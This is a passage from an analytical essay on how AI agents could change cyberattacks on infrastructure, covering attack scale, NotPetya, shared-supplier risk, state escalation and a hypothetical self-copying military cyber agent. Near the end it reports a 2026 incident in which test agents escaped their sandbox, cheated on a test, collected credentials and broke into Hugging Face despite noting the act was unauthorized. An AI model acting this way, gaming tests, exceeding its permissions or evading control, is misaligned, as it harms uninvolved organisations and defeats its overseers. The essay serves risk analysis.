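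Testing is the other difficulty. GTG-20006 tested its malware repeatedly, but a failed experiment on a working turbine may trip the turbine's protection and alert the operators. A state can buy the same model of controller and practise on it, and CyberAv3ngers' collection of engineering software suggests that patient hackers can prepare for several manufacturers' products. Copying a whole plant is much more expensive. Better simulations might eventually reduce this cost, though they would need accurate information about the site.

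AI agents could raise the intensity of attacks mainly by increasing the number of victims, because they can attack many sites at once, as the campaigns with ARTEX showed. They do much less to make each attack more severe, because a model cannot make a machine exceed its physical limits or get past a purely mechanical safety valve.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of advanced AI and critical infrastructure, lists lower barriers to expertise and shorter attack timelines among the main changes. That seems right for the reading and coding that an attack requires, but less so for the knowledge that exists only at the plant.

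AI could also improve speed, intensity and control all at once without removing the trade-off between them. A better-equipped group might become both faster and more precise, but still have to choose between more speed and more precision. Maschmeyer wrote that simultaneous gains in all three would support the rival view, that computers have revolutionised this kind of conflict. No public case yet shows AI producing such gains.

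### Many simple attacks at once

Attackers who will settle for any disruption can skip most of this, because they don't need to understand a town's water system to lock its staff out of a controller. In *Iran's cyber attack strategy is 'perfect weapon' against US* (Combs, 2026), Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust said Iran's attacks were not particularly sophisticated and succeeded through old systems, weak passwords and needless internet connections. Another security executive, Yiyi Miao of OPSWAT, added that even a crude attempt can cause real disruption, because a utility can't simply take its water system offline to patch it.

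The effects have been small so far. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine caused at most about 1.4 million person-hours of disruption (230,000 people × 6 hours). The failure in Braham caused at most 3,400 (1,700 people × 2 hours), and that ignores the tank that kept the water flowing. Attackers would need to hit about 400 towns like Braham to match the Ukrainian blackout. That is far more than the 51 attacks in CSIS's count, but the US has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, according to NPR.

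Adding up the harm from each attack separately may also underestimate the total, because towns may depend on the same few people for repairs. Suppose one technician looks after 20 small water systems and needs two hours at each to get it running by hand. If one system fails, its customers wait two hours. If all 20 fail together, the last town waits 40 hours, and its tank might run out before then. In that case, attacking many systems at once would turn a brief outage into a serious one, even if the attackers knew no more about the equipment.

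The number of targets is already growing. CyberAv3ngers compromised at least 75 controllers in the campaign that began in 2023, and the French refrigeration attack hit more than 700 businesses. Hackers heated some shop refrigerators in Europe to 49°C, according to NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*. Agents could extend such campaigns by finding exposed controllers and working out how to use each manufacturer's equipment. The FBI's evidence of disabled alarms suggests that an attack can be dangerous even when getting in is easy.

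Disconnecting controllers from the public internet is a simple defence and the best one. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency told utilities to do this and to keep the ability to run their systems manually. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, told NPR he had kept remote monitoring out of his own plant because it would cost too much to secure. Disconnection protects a plant from an attacker scanning the internet, however good the attacker's AI model is, but operators can no longer check a pump from home. Many small utilities adopted remote access because they had too few staff to do without it.

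## How damage spreads beyond the organisations attacked

The hackers who tampered with American water systems in July 2026 had to reach each controller separately, which limited the damage. An attack can do far more harm if it affects organisations that the attackers never dealt with. This can happen in four ways:

- Malicious code copies itself from one network to the next.
- A compromised supplier passes the attack on to its customers.
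- A flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it.
- One organisation stops working, and others that rely on it have to stop too, even though their own computers are fine.

Forscey and colleagues would call the last of these a chain reaction and the other three contagion. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in 2017, combined all four.

### NotPetya

By some estimates, about 90% of Ukrainian firms used the accounting program M.E.Doc. Hackers planted a backdoor in it in the spring of 2017. On 27 June, the day before a public holiday, the program's update server began sending NotPetya to customers.

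Once inside a network, NotPetya spread without human help. It used EternalBlue, an exploit developed by the NSA and leaked that April by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Microsoft had already released a patch for the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but many companies had not installed it. NotPetya also used Mimikatz, a tool that collects administrators' passwords from a computer's memory. With both tools, it could endanger a whole company through a single unpatched computer. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains that NotPetya could take the passwords from that computer and use them to get into patched ones.

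The attackers behind NotPetya wanted to paralyse Ukraine. The malware displayed a demand for a ransom in Bitcoin, but the attackers had kept no means of restoring the data. Victims included banks, ministries, the Kyiv metro and an airport, and the Chernobyl nuclear site lost its automatic radiation monitoring. An early estimate put 80% of infections in Ukraine, but the malware also infected multinationals through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

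The shipping company Maersk took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its staff worked mostly by hand during that time, so it handled only 20% less cargo than usual. The drug maker Merck could not supply some vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Paula Reed Ward reported in TribLive that staff at Heritage Valley, a hospital system in Pennsylvania, lost access for about a week to critical computers used in cardiology, radiology and surgery.

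The attack is usually estimated to have caused $10 billion in damage, but the number of victims is in doubt. According to Ward, an FBI official said the attack had 300 victims worldwide, but more than 1,500 people and organisations reported infections to Ukraine's police alone. Some losses are better documented. The US Justice Department, which charged six Russian officers in 2020, said that Heritage Valley, a FedEx subsidiary and a large drug maker together lost nearly $1 billion.

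### How far the losses travelled

Crosignani and colleagues traced the losses of eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx. The companies reported costs of about $1.8 billion. By a conservative estimate, their customers around the world lost another $7.3 billion in profits, about four times as much, because they could not get the goods and services they had ordered. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

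Crosignani and colleagues found no significant harm to the customers' own customers, or to the eight companies' suppliers. If losses had quadrupled again at each further step, the next step would have cost $29 billion and the one after that $117 billion.

Customers of the attacked firms kept investing and employing people by spending their cash reserves and drawing on existing credit lines, and some later replaced the suppliers that had failed them. Banks charged the affected customers more but did not cut their credit lines. An attack that also disabled banks would remove this protection.

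The study covers large companies outside Ukraine and Russia. It leaves out hospitals, government agencies and the small Ukrainian firms that NotPetya hit hardest, many of which presumably had less credit to draw on. Losses may have spread further among them.

### When self-spreading code keeps growing

An outbreak grows as long as each infected network infects more than one other on average. If it starts in one network and each infects two others, the tenth round of spread adds 1,024 networks and brings the total to 2,047. If each infects an average of 0.8 others, an outbreak that starts in 100 networks dies out after reaching about 500 (100 ÷ (1 − 0.8)).

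In May 2017, six weeks before NotPetya, WannaCry used the same Windows flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it disrupted many British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. WannaCry was written to stop if a certain web address responded. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that nobody owned the address, so he registered it, which stopped most new infections before the victims had repaired anything. Nobody found a similar off switch in NotPetya.

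AI could cause an outbreak to grow when it would otherwise have died out. Suppose malicious code can reach ten other networks from each one it infects. If its exploit works on 8% of them, each infection leads to 0.8 more on average, and the outbreak dies out. If a model doubles the success rate to 16% by adapting the exploit to each target, each infection leads to 1.6 more. An outbreak that starts with one infected network then produces about 110 new infections in the tenth round, and it keeps growing until it runs short of vulnerable networks or someone stops it.

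This would be hard in practice, partly because the code needs somewhere to run its model. If it relies on a hosted model, as LameHug did, the provider can cut it off. If it carries its own, it needs victims with powerful enough hardware, and copying such a large file is conspicuous. Adapting an exploit also takes time. The most advanced models needed hours to do it for PHP2Shell, whereas NotPetya's ready-made methods worked immediately. The agents in the best-documented state campaigns worked from machines the hackers controlled, unlike the self-copying military agents that Dubber and Lazar have imagined.

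States also have a selfish reason to avoid self-spreading code. NotPetya infected computers in Russia too, and a government that depends on the same software as its enemy can't easily keep an outbreak away from its own economy.

### One supplier and 1,000 customers

A shared supplier can leave the average risk unchanged while making a disaster much more likely. For example, 1,000 firms might each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If those risks are independent, there is almost no chance that every firm is breached in the same year, but if all the risk comes from a single supplier whose breach hits every firm, that chance is 1%.

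| | Independent risks | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms hit per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no firm is hit | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that 20 or more are hit | About 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are hit | Practically zero | 1% |

If each breach costs $1 million, an insurer that covers all 1,000 firms pays out $10 million in an average year in both cases. A reserve of $25 million would almost never run out if the risks were independent, but the insurer would need $1 billion to cover a breach through the shared supplier.

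Each firm may still be right to choose the shared supplier. If the supplier's specialists reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%, the average number of firms hit each year falls from ten to two. But all the firms still fail together in one year out of 500, and no individual firm has much reason to consider how that would affect everyone else.

The spies who compromised the software supplier SolarWinds before 2020 gained access to many more organisations than they are known to have exploited. About 18,000 customers installed an update containing the spies' malicious code. The spies, whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence, are known to have gone further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or 0.6% of those customers. Choosing so few targets helped them stay hidden for months. They probably also chose few because each intrusion needed a lot of skilled work.

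AI agents reduce the work involved, as the ConnectWise attack showed, but a spy agency would still have a reason to hold back because it needs secrecy. A government that wanted to disrupt as many customers as possible would not have that reason, since its victims would notice the attack anyway.

AI companies are also becoming shared suppliers. Thapa and colleagues warn that compromising the data, models or services behind an AI system could affect otherwise unconnected organisations. In their hypothetical example, an electricity company's AI assistant retrieves a document that an attacker has altered, then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. If several grid operators used the same assistant and document, they could make the same mistake on the same day.

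### The CrowdStrike outage

A supplier can cause widespread disruption without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but by then many computers could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

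The update did not erase the customers' data, and CrowdStrike helped them recover. An attacker in control of the same update system could have deleted data and delayed the repairs. The accident is good evidence of how far and fast a bad update can spread, but an attacker could probably do more harm the same way.

### The November 2026 outages

A run of outages in November 2026 led many people to suspect an AI-assisted attack. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide halt to US departures in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble on 16 November, as did Apple, Marriott and the NSA the next day, according to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

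The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals or other bad actors had caused them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The companies also said they had no evidence of an attack. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI agents were not responsible. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update.

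The timing alone is weak evidence of a common cause. If such outages happened independently and averaged two a week, a week with seven or more would occur about once every four years. By the researcher Rohit Krishnan's count, this was probably the worst such run since August 2013 (TechRadar, *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years*, 2026). That is unusual, but well within what chance could produce.

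The NSA's outage has an indirect link to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after staff installed patches for the PHP flaws that researchers had found with AI. The NSA said only that its network went down during scheduled maintenance. The two accounts are compatible, since organisations often install patches during maintenance.

Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt told TechRadar that a few months earlier, security teams would have taken longer to test updates and introduced them gradually. They now feel they have to hurry because attackers use AI to find the same flaws.

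A software maker with a million customers can send a patch to 10,000 of them and wait a day before sending it to the rest. If the patch is faulty, 99% of the customers escape the damage. But attackers can study the patch as soon as the first customers receive it. If AI cuts the average time they need to exploit a flaw from 72 hours to 24, a one-day wait uses up all of the time available rather than a third of it. AI can therefore make accidents like CrowdStrike's more likely even if no attacker succeeds, because software makers who fear an attack have less time to catch their own mistakes.

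### The warning about encryption

Encryption may be the most widely shared component, because banks, websites and software makers everywhere rely on the same few algorithms. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use", but judged that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

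The NSA sounded more alarmed in its own advice that day. It called the discoveries and the prospect of quantum computers a "significant threat" and urged the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers (NSA, 2026). Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam thought the two statements were "answering different questions", according to ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. An algorithm can be safe today and still be a bad choice for a secret that must last 20 years, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption.

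The agencies did not explain what the companies had found. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published an AI model's theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the agencies meant this research. There is reason to doubt that they meant only this, because they referred to several companies and to cryptography already in use, and the NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several older methods, including some widely used to protect websites and software, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

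Outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. Britain's NCSC said Anthropic's attack would need computing resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". This is reassuring about the published result, but nobody outside the companies and governments involved can judge the undisclosed ones.

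How the damage from a real cryptographic break would spread depends on what the break let attackers do. If they could only read recorded messages, the intelligence loss would be huge, but services would keep running. Forged digital signatures would be more disruptive, because computers check a signature before installing an update to make sure it comes from the software maker. An attacker who could forge one and get the false update to customers would not need to break into the maker the way the NotPetya attackers broke into the company behind M.E.Doc.

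Replacing a broken algorithm would take years. In June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum encryption by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031, with everything else to follow by 2035. ITPro cited a report that only 27% of companies were on course to be ready in time. An attacker with a secret way to break the algorithm could use it for much of that period, so the danger depends partly on whether defenders learn of such discoveries first. In this case, the companies told the government before any known attack.

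### What the worst case might cost

In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a hypothetical scenario in which an attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, 350 times the usual estimate for NotPetya. That averages $700 billion a year, or roughly 0.7% of world output. It would be a serious global shock, though smaller than the 2008 financial crisis.

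The insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer has argued that the historical record suggests otherwise, because he found that past cyber catastrophes cost far less than natural disasters and that their damage was reversible. NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, less than a tenth of the roughly $125 billion caused by Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Maersk replaced its computers in ten days, far less than the decade it may take to rebuild a flooded city.

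Lloyd's and Johansmeyer could both be right, because they are answering different questions. A scenario like Lloyd's shows how large a loss could be if certain things went wrong. It is weak evidence that those things will happen, because the people who write it choose what goes wrong and for how long. Johansmeyer's evidence comes from real events, which makes it a better guide to the next ordinary cyber catastrophe.

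*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts on 24 risks. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by late 2030 at more than 10%, even with practical safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The estimate also covers biological and other weapons, so it doesn't show the risk from cyberattacks alone.

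The experts' numbers also look high. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new safeguards are added, and the other six more than 5%. If the risks were independent, there would be at least an 89% chance of one or more such catastrophes within five years. The risks overlap, so the combined chance should be lower. Even so, the survey is better for ranking dangers than for estimating their probability.

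### When the past would be a poor guide

A short record provides little evidence about how likely rare events are. If a shared supplier has a 1% chance each year of a breach that ruins all its customers, there is a 78% chance that 25 years will pass without one (0.99²⁵). Likewise, 25 years without a trillion-dollar cyberattack would be likely even if the yearly risk were 1%. If the risk were 10%, the chance of going 25 years without one would be only 7%, so the record is good evidence against frequent catastrophes.

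The record of past attacks also reflects what the attackers wanted. A government at war might use the kind of access that the SolarWinds spies and Volt Typhoon gained very differently, and peacetime data cannot show how much damage that would do.

Recovery has sometimes depended on luck. According to journalist Andy Greenberg's history of NotPetya, Maersk's only surviving copy of the data that controlled access to its network was on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before NotPetya could reach it. Without that copy, recovery would have taken much longer. An attacker who used AI agents to find and delete backups across many companies could make such damage much harder to reverse, but they would first need access to the backups.

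Companies have also recovered with help from others that were still operating. NotPetya's indirect victims could borrow from banks and buy from other suppliers. An attack on payments would affect borrowers and lenders at once, and an exploit that worked on a whole industry's software would leave customers with no alternative supplier. Lloyd's choice of target is therefore sensible, even if its figure is very uncertain.

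AI is a further reason for caution about past loss figures, since most of them come from before capable AI agents existed. In June 2026 the heads of the US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI was already increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. They also expected AI to improve defence over time. Old loss figures would become misleading soonest if attackers gained speed before defenders did, because past victims usually had days to repair the damage from one attack before facing another.

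## When states might escalate, by choice or by accident

Cyberattacks have done much less harm than they could have, partly because the attackers held back. The spies behind the SolarWinds breach did not exploit most of the networks they could have entered, and Volt Typhoon has caused no known disruption. AI-assisted intrusions are more likely to stay contained if governments keep holding back and their AI agents act as those governments intend.

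Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side sees as crossing an important line. A government could escalate within cyberspace by answering espionage with sabotage, or beyond it by answering a hack with an air strike.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

By 2020, no state had openly answered another state's cyberattack with military force (Healey and Jervis, *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, 2020). The United States and Israel had used force against hackers, but those hackers worked for Islamic State and Hamas, which had little ability to escalate.

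In an influential paper, *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan (2019) argue that a government may have no suitable cyberattack ready when a crisis begins. A bomb can destroy a hangar or a factory, but an exploit works only on particular software, and hackers need access to the target before they can use it. They can lose both overnight if the victim installs a patch. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its capabilities "rarely last 6 months". Each exchange of attacks also uses up access and exploits, so both sides have to stop and rebuild, which gives them time to calm down.

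Cyberattacks also do limited damage compared with war. Hurricane Sandy left more than 8.5 million Americans without power in 2012, many of them for weeks, and about 50 people died because of the long outages. Borghard and Lonergan think a cyberattack that caused outages on that scale might kill about as many. That would be a disaster, and close to the threshold in California's law, but even a small bombing campaign can kill more people.

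Besides using up an exploit, a cyberattack often gives away access that the government was using to spy. Gathering intelligence on a target can take perhaps 100 times as much effort as the attack itself, so leaders hesitate to waste that work. Cyberattacks had caused no reported direct deaths by 2019, so the public had little reason to demand a military response.

Borghard and Lonergan acknowledge an important exception. If the stakes are very high and a government wants to escalate but has no suitable cyberattack ready, it may use military force instead. The Lonergans' later book, *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace*, also makes an exception for threats to nuclear command systems.

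Governments tolerate a great deal of spying partly because they do it themselves. President Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and added that he thought America did it better. Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* quoted him in December 2026 in its report on the suspected Chinese breaches, but he was probably not responding to them, because Diario de Cuyo's *China habría hackeado varias agencias de Estados Unidos* dates the interview to shortly before he met Xi Jinping in November. In May he had similarly told Xi that America does "a lot of stuff to you that you don't know about", according to NDTV's *We Spy Like Hell On Them*. These remarks are good evidence that a leader can treat large thefts of secrets as normal, but not that he would treat sabotage the same way.

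### What surveys and war games found

In a survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks that had the same result, such as the destruction of a power plant, but were carried out by hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons. According to Healey and Jervis's summary, people considered the hack less severe and were "considerably more restrained" about answering it with force. Kreps and Schneider call this difference a firebreak because it may keep a cyber conflict from turning into a war.

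Healey and Jervis find the same result worrying because an enemy might think it could safely destroy a power plant with a cyberattack if Americans would not respond forcefully.

In another experiment, 800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, chose how to respond to a crisis. About 52% de-escalated, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose offensive operations, according to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). The majority for restraint is limited reassurance, because a single leader may make the decision. If ten leaders each faced a crisis and independently had an 18% chance of choosing offensive operations, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%.

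Surveys of internet users may not predict how leaders would act, because leaders have advisers and much more to lose. Preferences may also vary by nationality. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* reports polls in which Americans preferred proportional responses, while Russians tended to prefer either escalation or de-escalation. American surveys are therefore a poor guide to how the Russian government would react.

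*What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way to respond without using force. Trump did this in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. He called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems, and Iran did not respond violently.

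In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used war games in which 580 players managed a crisis involving both cyber operations and nuclear weapons. Fear about their own vulnerabilities gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerability did encourage them to delegate launch decisions in advance or automate them. Overconfidence in their own exploits was more dangerous, because it encouraged aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces.

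### Why restraint may fail in a crisis

Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have mostly worked as a pressure release. They think this happened because the major powers were at peace and wanted to stay that way, and they describe three ways it could change.

Competition in cyberspace could become intense enough to start a crisis by itself. The US military's central cyber force grew from 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, and its rivals expanded too. Healey and Jervis argue that attackers also became bolder with old methods, which the general growth of computing over those years would not explain. Stealing emails was neither rare nor advanced in 1998, but in 2016 Russia published stolen emails to influence an American election.

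A crisis over an unrelated issue, such as a territorial dispute, could also make governments willing to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

The third danger is what Healey and Jervis call the "escalation inversion". When war seems likely, leaders may think they will gain by attacking first, before the enemy patches its systems or attacks. Healey and Jervis compare this with 1914, when mobilisation timetables made governments afraid to wait. This is dangerous even if the attack would fail, because leaders may launch it if they believe it might work.

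Borghard and Lonergan would point out that using an exploit almost guarantees losing it, which is a reason to wait. Both arguments can be right about different leaders, because a leader who expects peace to hold will save a valuable exploit, but one who expects war soon has little reason to.

Nuclear-armed rivals of similar strength have not yet been through a serious crisis in which both used cyber operations, so past restraint is weak evidence of how they would act in one, according to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*. Some retaliation may also have stayed secret, which makes the historical record even less reliable.

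### How AI could weaken restraint

AI could weaken the claim that cyberattacks are too slow and unreliable to be useful for escalation. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) argues that cyberattacks have rarely had large strategic effects partly because attackers could not predict the results or bring together enough experts. AI agents could ease the shortage of experts, as the campaigns with ARTEX suggest, but they have done less to make results predictable, especially at physical plants.

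A larger supply of exploits could make leaders more or less likely to escalate. If a government can replace an exploit in a day, it loses less by using one, which weakens Borghard and Lonergan's argument about hidden losses. But it also has less reason to strike first for fear that its exploits will stop working. The danger may be greatest when a government has a few irreplaceable exploits and its rival is using AI to find and fix flaws quickly.

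More intrusions also give governments more chances to mistake spying for preparation for sabotage. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a government might make this mistake and attack first. A government might also identify real preparations correctly and start a war over an attack that the other side was only keeping in reserve.

Suppose a government finds 20 intrusions in sensitive networks during a crisis and has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for an imminent attack. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If AI agents increase the number of intrusions to 200, that chance rises to 87%. But officials who see ten times as many intrusions may become less alarmed by each. If the chance of a mistake fell to 0.1% per intrusion, the total risk would return to 18%. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that studies have found little correlation between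 cyberattacks and escalation, which fits the idea that governments get used to them.

States do sometimes misread events as hostile acts by a rival. According to US intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin was convinced that the 2016 release of the Panama Papers, a collection of leaked financial records, was an American covert action. Healey and Jervis say this belief was partly why he decided to interfere in that year's US election.

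Attacks as fast as Storm-0940's could leave leaders less time to think and might make them feel they had to retaliate before they understood what was happening. In most cases they could wait, because disconnecting a network can stop an intruder faster than retaliation can, and a government that has lost its email for a day can still respond the next week. Attacks on nuclear command systems are different because leaders might fear losing the ability to respond at all.

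Attribution may become harder as hackers share tools such as ARTEX, because finding a shared tool on a network reveals little about who put it there. AI can also remove the habits that analysts recognise in a group's malware. A government that expects to remain anonymous may attack more often. But uncertainty about the attacker also slows retaliation, which Borghard and Lonergan consider a source of restraint. The worst outcome would be a government confidently blaming the wrong country, which becomes more likely if one country's hackers can easily imitate another's.

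AI also gives weaker states and the groups that work for them more reach, so more governments could start a crisis, and some of them have less to lose. But it could also reduce one danger that Borghard and Lonergan identified, because a weak state with a usable cyberattack has an alternative to missiles.

Groups outside the government's direct control are a harder problem. In August 2026 a US presidential memorandum ordered a programme that would let private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal supervision. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* explains that, under the programme, a group is presumed to have no connection to a foreign government unless intelligence agencies can clearly establish one. Some criminals secretly work for governments, so a company could attack a foreign state's hackers without knowing it. The memorandum forbids operations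 likely to cause deaths or serious injuries or to amount to an armed attack, but it does not exclude AI agents.

All these effects could change as defenders adopt AI too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways AI may affect cyber conflict, some of which favour defenders. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, attackers will probably benefit first, but AI may make cyber conflict more stable in the long run, which would be little help in a crisis before then.

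### Dubber and Lazar's runaway weapon

A government could also escalate by accident. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that states will build military AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out attacks without human involvement, and that one could escape and cause a catastrophe.

Threatening an enemy's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful form of coercion, so a military would probably design its agents to attack infrastructure. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand" that attacks the enemy's infrastructure if the government that built it is destroyed or cut off from the internet. The name comes from the nuclear "dead hand", an automated system that could retaliate even after an attack had killed a country's leaders. Dubber and Lazar think a cyber version would appeal especially to smaller states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They also expect some states to deploy agents before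 testing them properly, because each state fears falling behind.

Unlike an autonomous tank, which eventually runs out of fuel, an AI agent can keep operating by copying itself to other computers. It might start copying itself because this helps it complete its task, or its designers might build in the ability. It could also split its model into pieces, run them on machines in different countries and keep spare copies of each piece to replace those that defenders removed.

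If people then lost control of the agent, they would have to find every piece to be sure of stopping it. Meanwhile, it could keep attacking the infrastructure its designers had told it to target. Dubber and Lazar think removing it completely might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications networks.

The evidence from 2026 that states want such agents is stronger than the evidence that they will give up control of them. According to Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*, the White House promised in March to adopt AI agents that could "securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security says reporting in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos in offensive operations. Neither case shows that a government wants agents to choose their own targets or attack without orders.

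The dead hand is one of the weakest parts of the argument. It deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but an enemy that knows can search for the agent and fix the flaws it relies on. If access typically lasts less than six months, the agent would have to keep breaking into new systems undetected for years. It could also mistake a damaged undersea cable for the destruction of its own country. A desperate government might still build one, but most would have good reasons not to.

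Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile for real networks. They point out that NotPetya and WannaCry did more than $14 billion in damage even though neither could adapt. The objection is weaker now that GPT-6.2 Astra can work through an unfamiliar, well-protected network by itself. The strongest evidence about loss of control comes from an accident in July 2026.

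### How OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but they could install software through a package service called Artifactory. They used that service to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. The dates below come from two OpenAI sources, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

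| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left notes for one another and got onto the internet | An internal team saw some of this, but its importance did not reach the leaders who later handled the incident |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took control of the package service and overloaded it | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June and let the test continue |
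| 5 to 7 July | Lost their original message board | Removed passwords, blocked known routes and restarted the tests |
| 8 to 10 July | Got online again and collected 14 Hugging Face credentials | Had not noticed |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | Had not noticed |
| 13 to 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Noticed on 19 July and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

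The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and broke into a customer's application at another cloud company, Modal. They were looking for answers to the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating, but they believed the test would also check how they had got them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

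Some agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their instructions. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but went back to pursuing its goal. Another paused before running code on the company's systems, and a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Agents also began collecting passwords and access for the group, even when this did not help with their own tasks.

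The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can leave a test environment, cooperate without permission and attack organisations that nobody chose as targets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had feared.

The sandbox escape is weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use. OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had switched off safeguards that its public products use. An expert told Gold (2026), for *What went wrong*, that the sandbox was not fully cut off from the network. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thought OpenAI had been "maybe a little sloppy". But a military in a hurry could be careless too, and it would also be asking its agents to hack.

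The harm was limited. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or software packages, which could have spread an attack to its users. The WorkOS break-in, in which an agent also escaped from a test, was similarly small. Some escapes don't involve an attack on another company. OpenAI had paused a different model after it left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

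### The computing power an escaped agent would need

The Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence for Dubber and Lazar's claims about copying. The agents pooled computing power, but it came from OpenAI's own test runs, which the company could stop. OpenAI's summary does not report that the model copied itself to outside machines.

A copy of the agent would need hardware with enough memory to run it. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes. One specialised server with eight 80-gigabyte chips could hold it, but it would take at least 63 ordinary computers with eight gigabytes to spare on each. Each token would have to pass through all 63 machines in turn. With a 50-millisecond delay at each step, one token would take about 3.2 seconds and a 1,000-token plan about 53 minutes.

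That is far too slow for the rapid attacks that make today's agents effective, but an agent planning to stay hidden for months might manage at that speed. Dubber and Lazar admit that delays and limited bandwidth would restrict such an agent, and in 2025 they thought a workable version was a few years away. They also expect an agent to put full copies of itself only on powerful, neglected machines, and tiny programs elsewhere. Running on expensive chips for months without their owner noticing seems harder than moving the files. Dubber and Lazar cite several breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left networks without timely detection.

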